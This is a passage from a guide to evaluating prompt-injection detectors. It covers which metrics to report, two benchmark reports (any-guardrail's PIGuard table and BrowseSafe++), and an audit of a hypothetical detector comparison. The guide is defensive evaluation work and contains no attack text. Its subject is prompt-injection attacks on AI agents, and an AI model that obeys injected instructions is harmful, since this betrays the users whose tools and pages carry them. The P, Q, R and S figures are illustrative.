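| Each threshold at full precision, with the data and rule that set it | Mistaking a difference in thresholds for a difference in detectors |
| Source and number of benign inputs, for setting thresholds and for testing | Expecting the same FPR on unrelated traffic |
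| Realized FPR for each benign source | Taking the target for the result, or missing one bad source in an average |
| Recall at two or more false-positive rates chosen in advance | Picking the rate that favours one detector |
| Recall for each attack family | Missing a family that the detector almost never catches |
| AUROC | Blaming weak ranking for a misplaced threshold |
| Recall and FPR at the default threshold | Overlooking what users get if they never change it |
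| Paired intervals for differences | Treating a chance difference as a real one |
| Unit of counting, and the usual length of an input | Comparing a rate per window with a rate per document |
| Overlap with each detector's training data | Rewarding a detector for familiar inputs |
| Number and treatment of refusals and failed outputs | Improving a judge's results by leaving out hard inputs |
| Judge prompts, and how the researchers chose them | Judging a model by one badly or luckily chosen prompt |
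| Scores, labels and sources for every input | Having to accept the researchers' choice of threshold |

A false-alarm rate depends on the unit being counted, which is easy to forget because it often seems obvious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. The input format can also change which detector scores higher. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML pages, but a lower one when the same pages are converted to Markdown.

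Scores are the most useful item to release, since readers can use them to recompute the thresholds, the AUROC and the intervals. If the inputs are confidential, researchers can still release each input's score, label, source and attack family without its text.

Recall on a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on recall against attackers who adapt to the detector.

#### Two examples of current practice

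Mozilla.ai's documentation for any-guardrail includes a benchmark table for each detector. The table on the *PIGuard* page has columns for the dataset and its revision, the metric, the threshold, the test software, the source of the result and possible contamination. Few research papers put this much information in the table itself. The threshold entry, "native-valid", means that the results use the detector's own verdict, so they are not a matched comparison.

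The table omits details needed to interpret several entries. It lists every dataset revision as "unspecified" and gives no sample sizes. PIGuard's FPR on NotInject appears as 0.0842105, which equals 8/95, so the test used 95 prompts or a multiple of 95, although NotInject has 339. If it used 95, the true rate could be between about 4% and 16%. The two BIPIA rows give only F1. The only contamination warning is on the NotInject row, although Liu found that BIPIA also overlaps with PIGuard's training data.

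*BrowseSafe++* does well on several other items. It reports FPR next to F1 for all sixteen models it tests on text, separates the three text formats and shows the effect of refusals for the model that refused most. Its control pages prevent a detector from succeeding just by recognising the topic or layout of attacked pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard, the benchmark's own detector, has the best results on HTML pages, with a recall of about 98% and an FPR of 1.35%. It was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, while the general-purpose models were only given a prompt. The comparison shows that this training works for such pages, but BrowseSafe-Guard might lose some of its lead on pages from another source.

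The way the researchers selected attacks could also raise recall. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each voted twice on whether a page from live traffic contained an injection, and the researchers kept the page only if at least four of the six votes were yes. Attacks that fool these models are therefore mostly missing from the test, which probably helps GPT-5.5 in particular.

### Auditing a table that uses 0.5 throughout

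Suppose a paper introduces a detector, P, and compares it with two public classifiers, Q and R, and a judge, S, that returns only verdicts. The classifiers all use a threshold of 0.5. The test set has 1,000 attacks and 500 benign prompts:

| Detector | Recall | FPR | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 94% | 8.0% | 0.949 | 0.97 |
| S | 88% | 3.0% | 0.928 | – |
| Q | 84% | 1.2% | 0.910 | 0.96 |
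| R | 76% | 5.0% | 0.852 | 0.93 |

According to a note in the paper, S gave no usable verdict on 50 of the attacks, and these were left out. The paper concludes that P is the best detector because it has the highest F1.

#### What the table supports

Q is better than R on this data at every FPR from 1.2% to 5.0%, because it has higher recall and a lower FPR. The differences of 80 attacks and 19 false alarms are too large to be due to chance. S is probably better than R too, even if all 50 unusable verdicts count as misses, but the difference between 15 and 25 false alarms is less certain.

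The table also shows how P and Q perform at their default thresholds. If the email company's traffic resembled these benign prompts, P would raise about 8,000 false alarms a day and Q about 1,200. The company's staff can review 200 flags, so neither default is usable there.

#### What it doesn't support

The table doesn't show that P is better than Q. At Q's FPR of 1.2%, P's recall could be anywhere from 0% to 94%, and an AUROC of 0.97 doesn't narrow that range. P's lead in F1 depends on a test set in which two thirds of the inputs are attacks. With 5,000 benign prompts instead of 500 and the same error rates, F1 would be 0.88 for Q, 0.86 for S and 0.80 for P, which reverses the order of the top three.

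The comparison between S and Q depends on how a product treats unusable verdicts. S caught 836 attacks, which is 88% of the 950 it answered but 83.6% of all 1,000. If the product treats unusable verdicts as passes, S's recall is 83.6%, slightly below Q's, and its FPR is higher, so Q looks better. If the product treats them as flags, S's recall is 88.6%, and the table isn't enough to tell which detector is better.

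The table gives no information about an FPR of 0.1%, because a test with 500 benign prompts can't measure a rate that low. The table also omits the source of those prompts and whether any detector had been trained on the attacks.

#### What to request from the authors

| Open question | Request |
|---|---|
| Does P catch more than Q at 1% FPR? | Scores for every input, and at least 4,000 further benign inputs, half for setting thresholds and half for testing |
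| Is S better than Q? | The prompt, the token probabilities, and the number of unusable verdicts on benign prompts |
| Will the results hold on the reader's traffic? | The source of the benign prompts, and the FPR on tool outputs and hard-benign inputs |
| Does P recognise attacks that it trained on? | The source and family of each attack, and the training data of P, Q and R |

Suppose 600 of the attacks come from a collection that supplied some of P's training data but none of Q's. P caught 594 of those 600 and Q caught 504. Of the other 400, which come from unfamiliar sources, P caught 346 (86.5%) and Q caught 336 (84%). On these attacks, P's lead in recall shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, which could be chance, and at these thresholds P still raises more than six times as many false alarms as Q.
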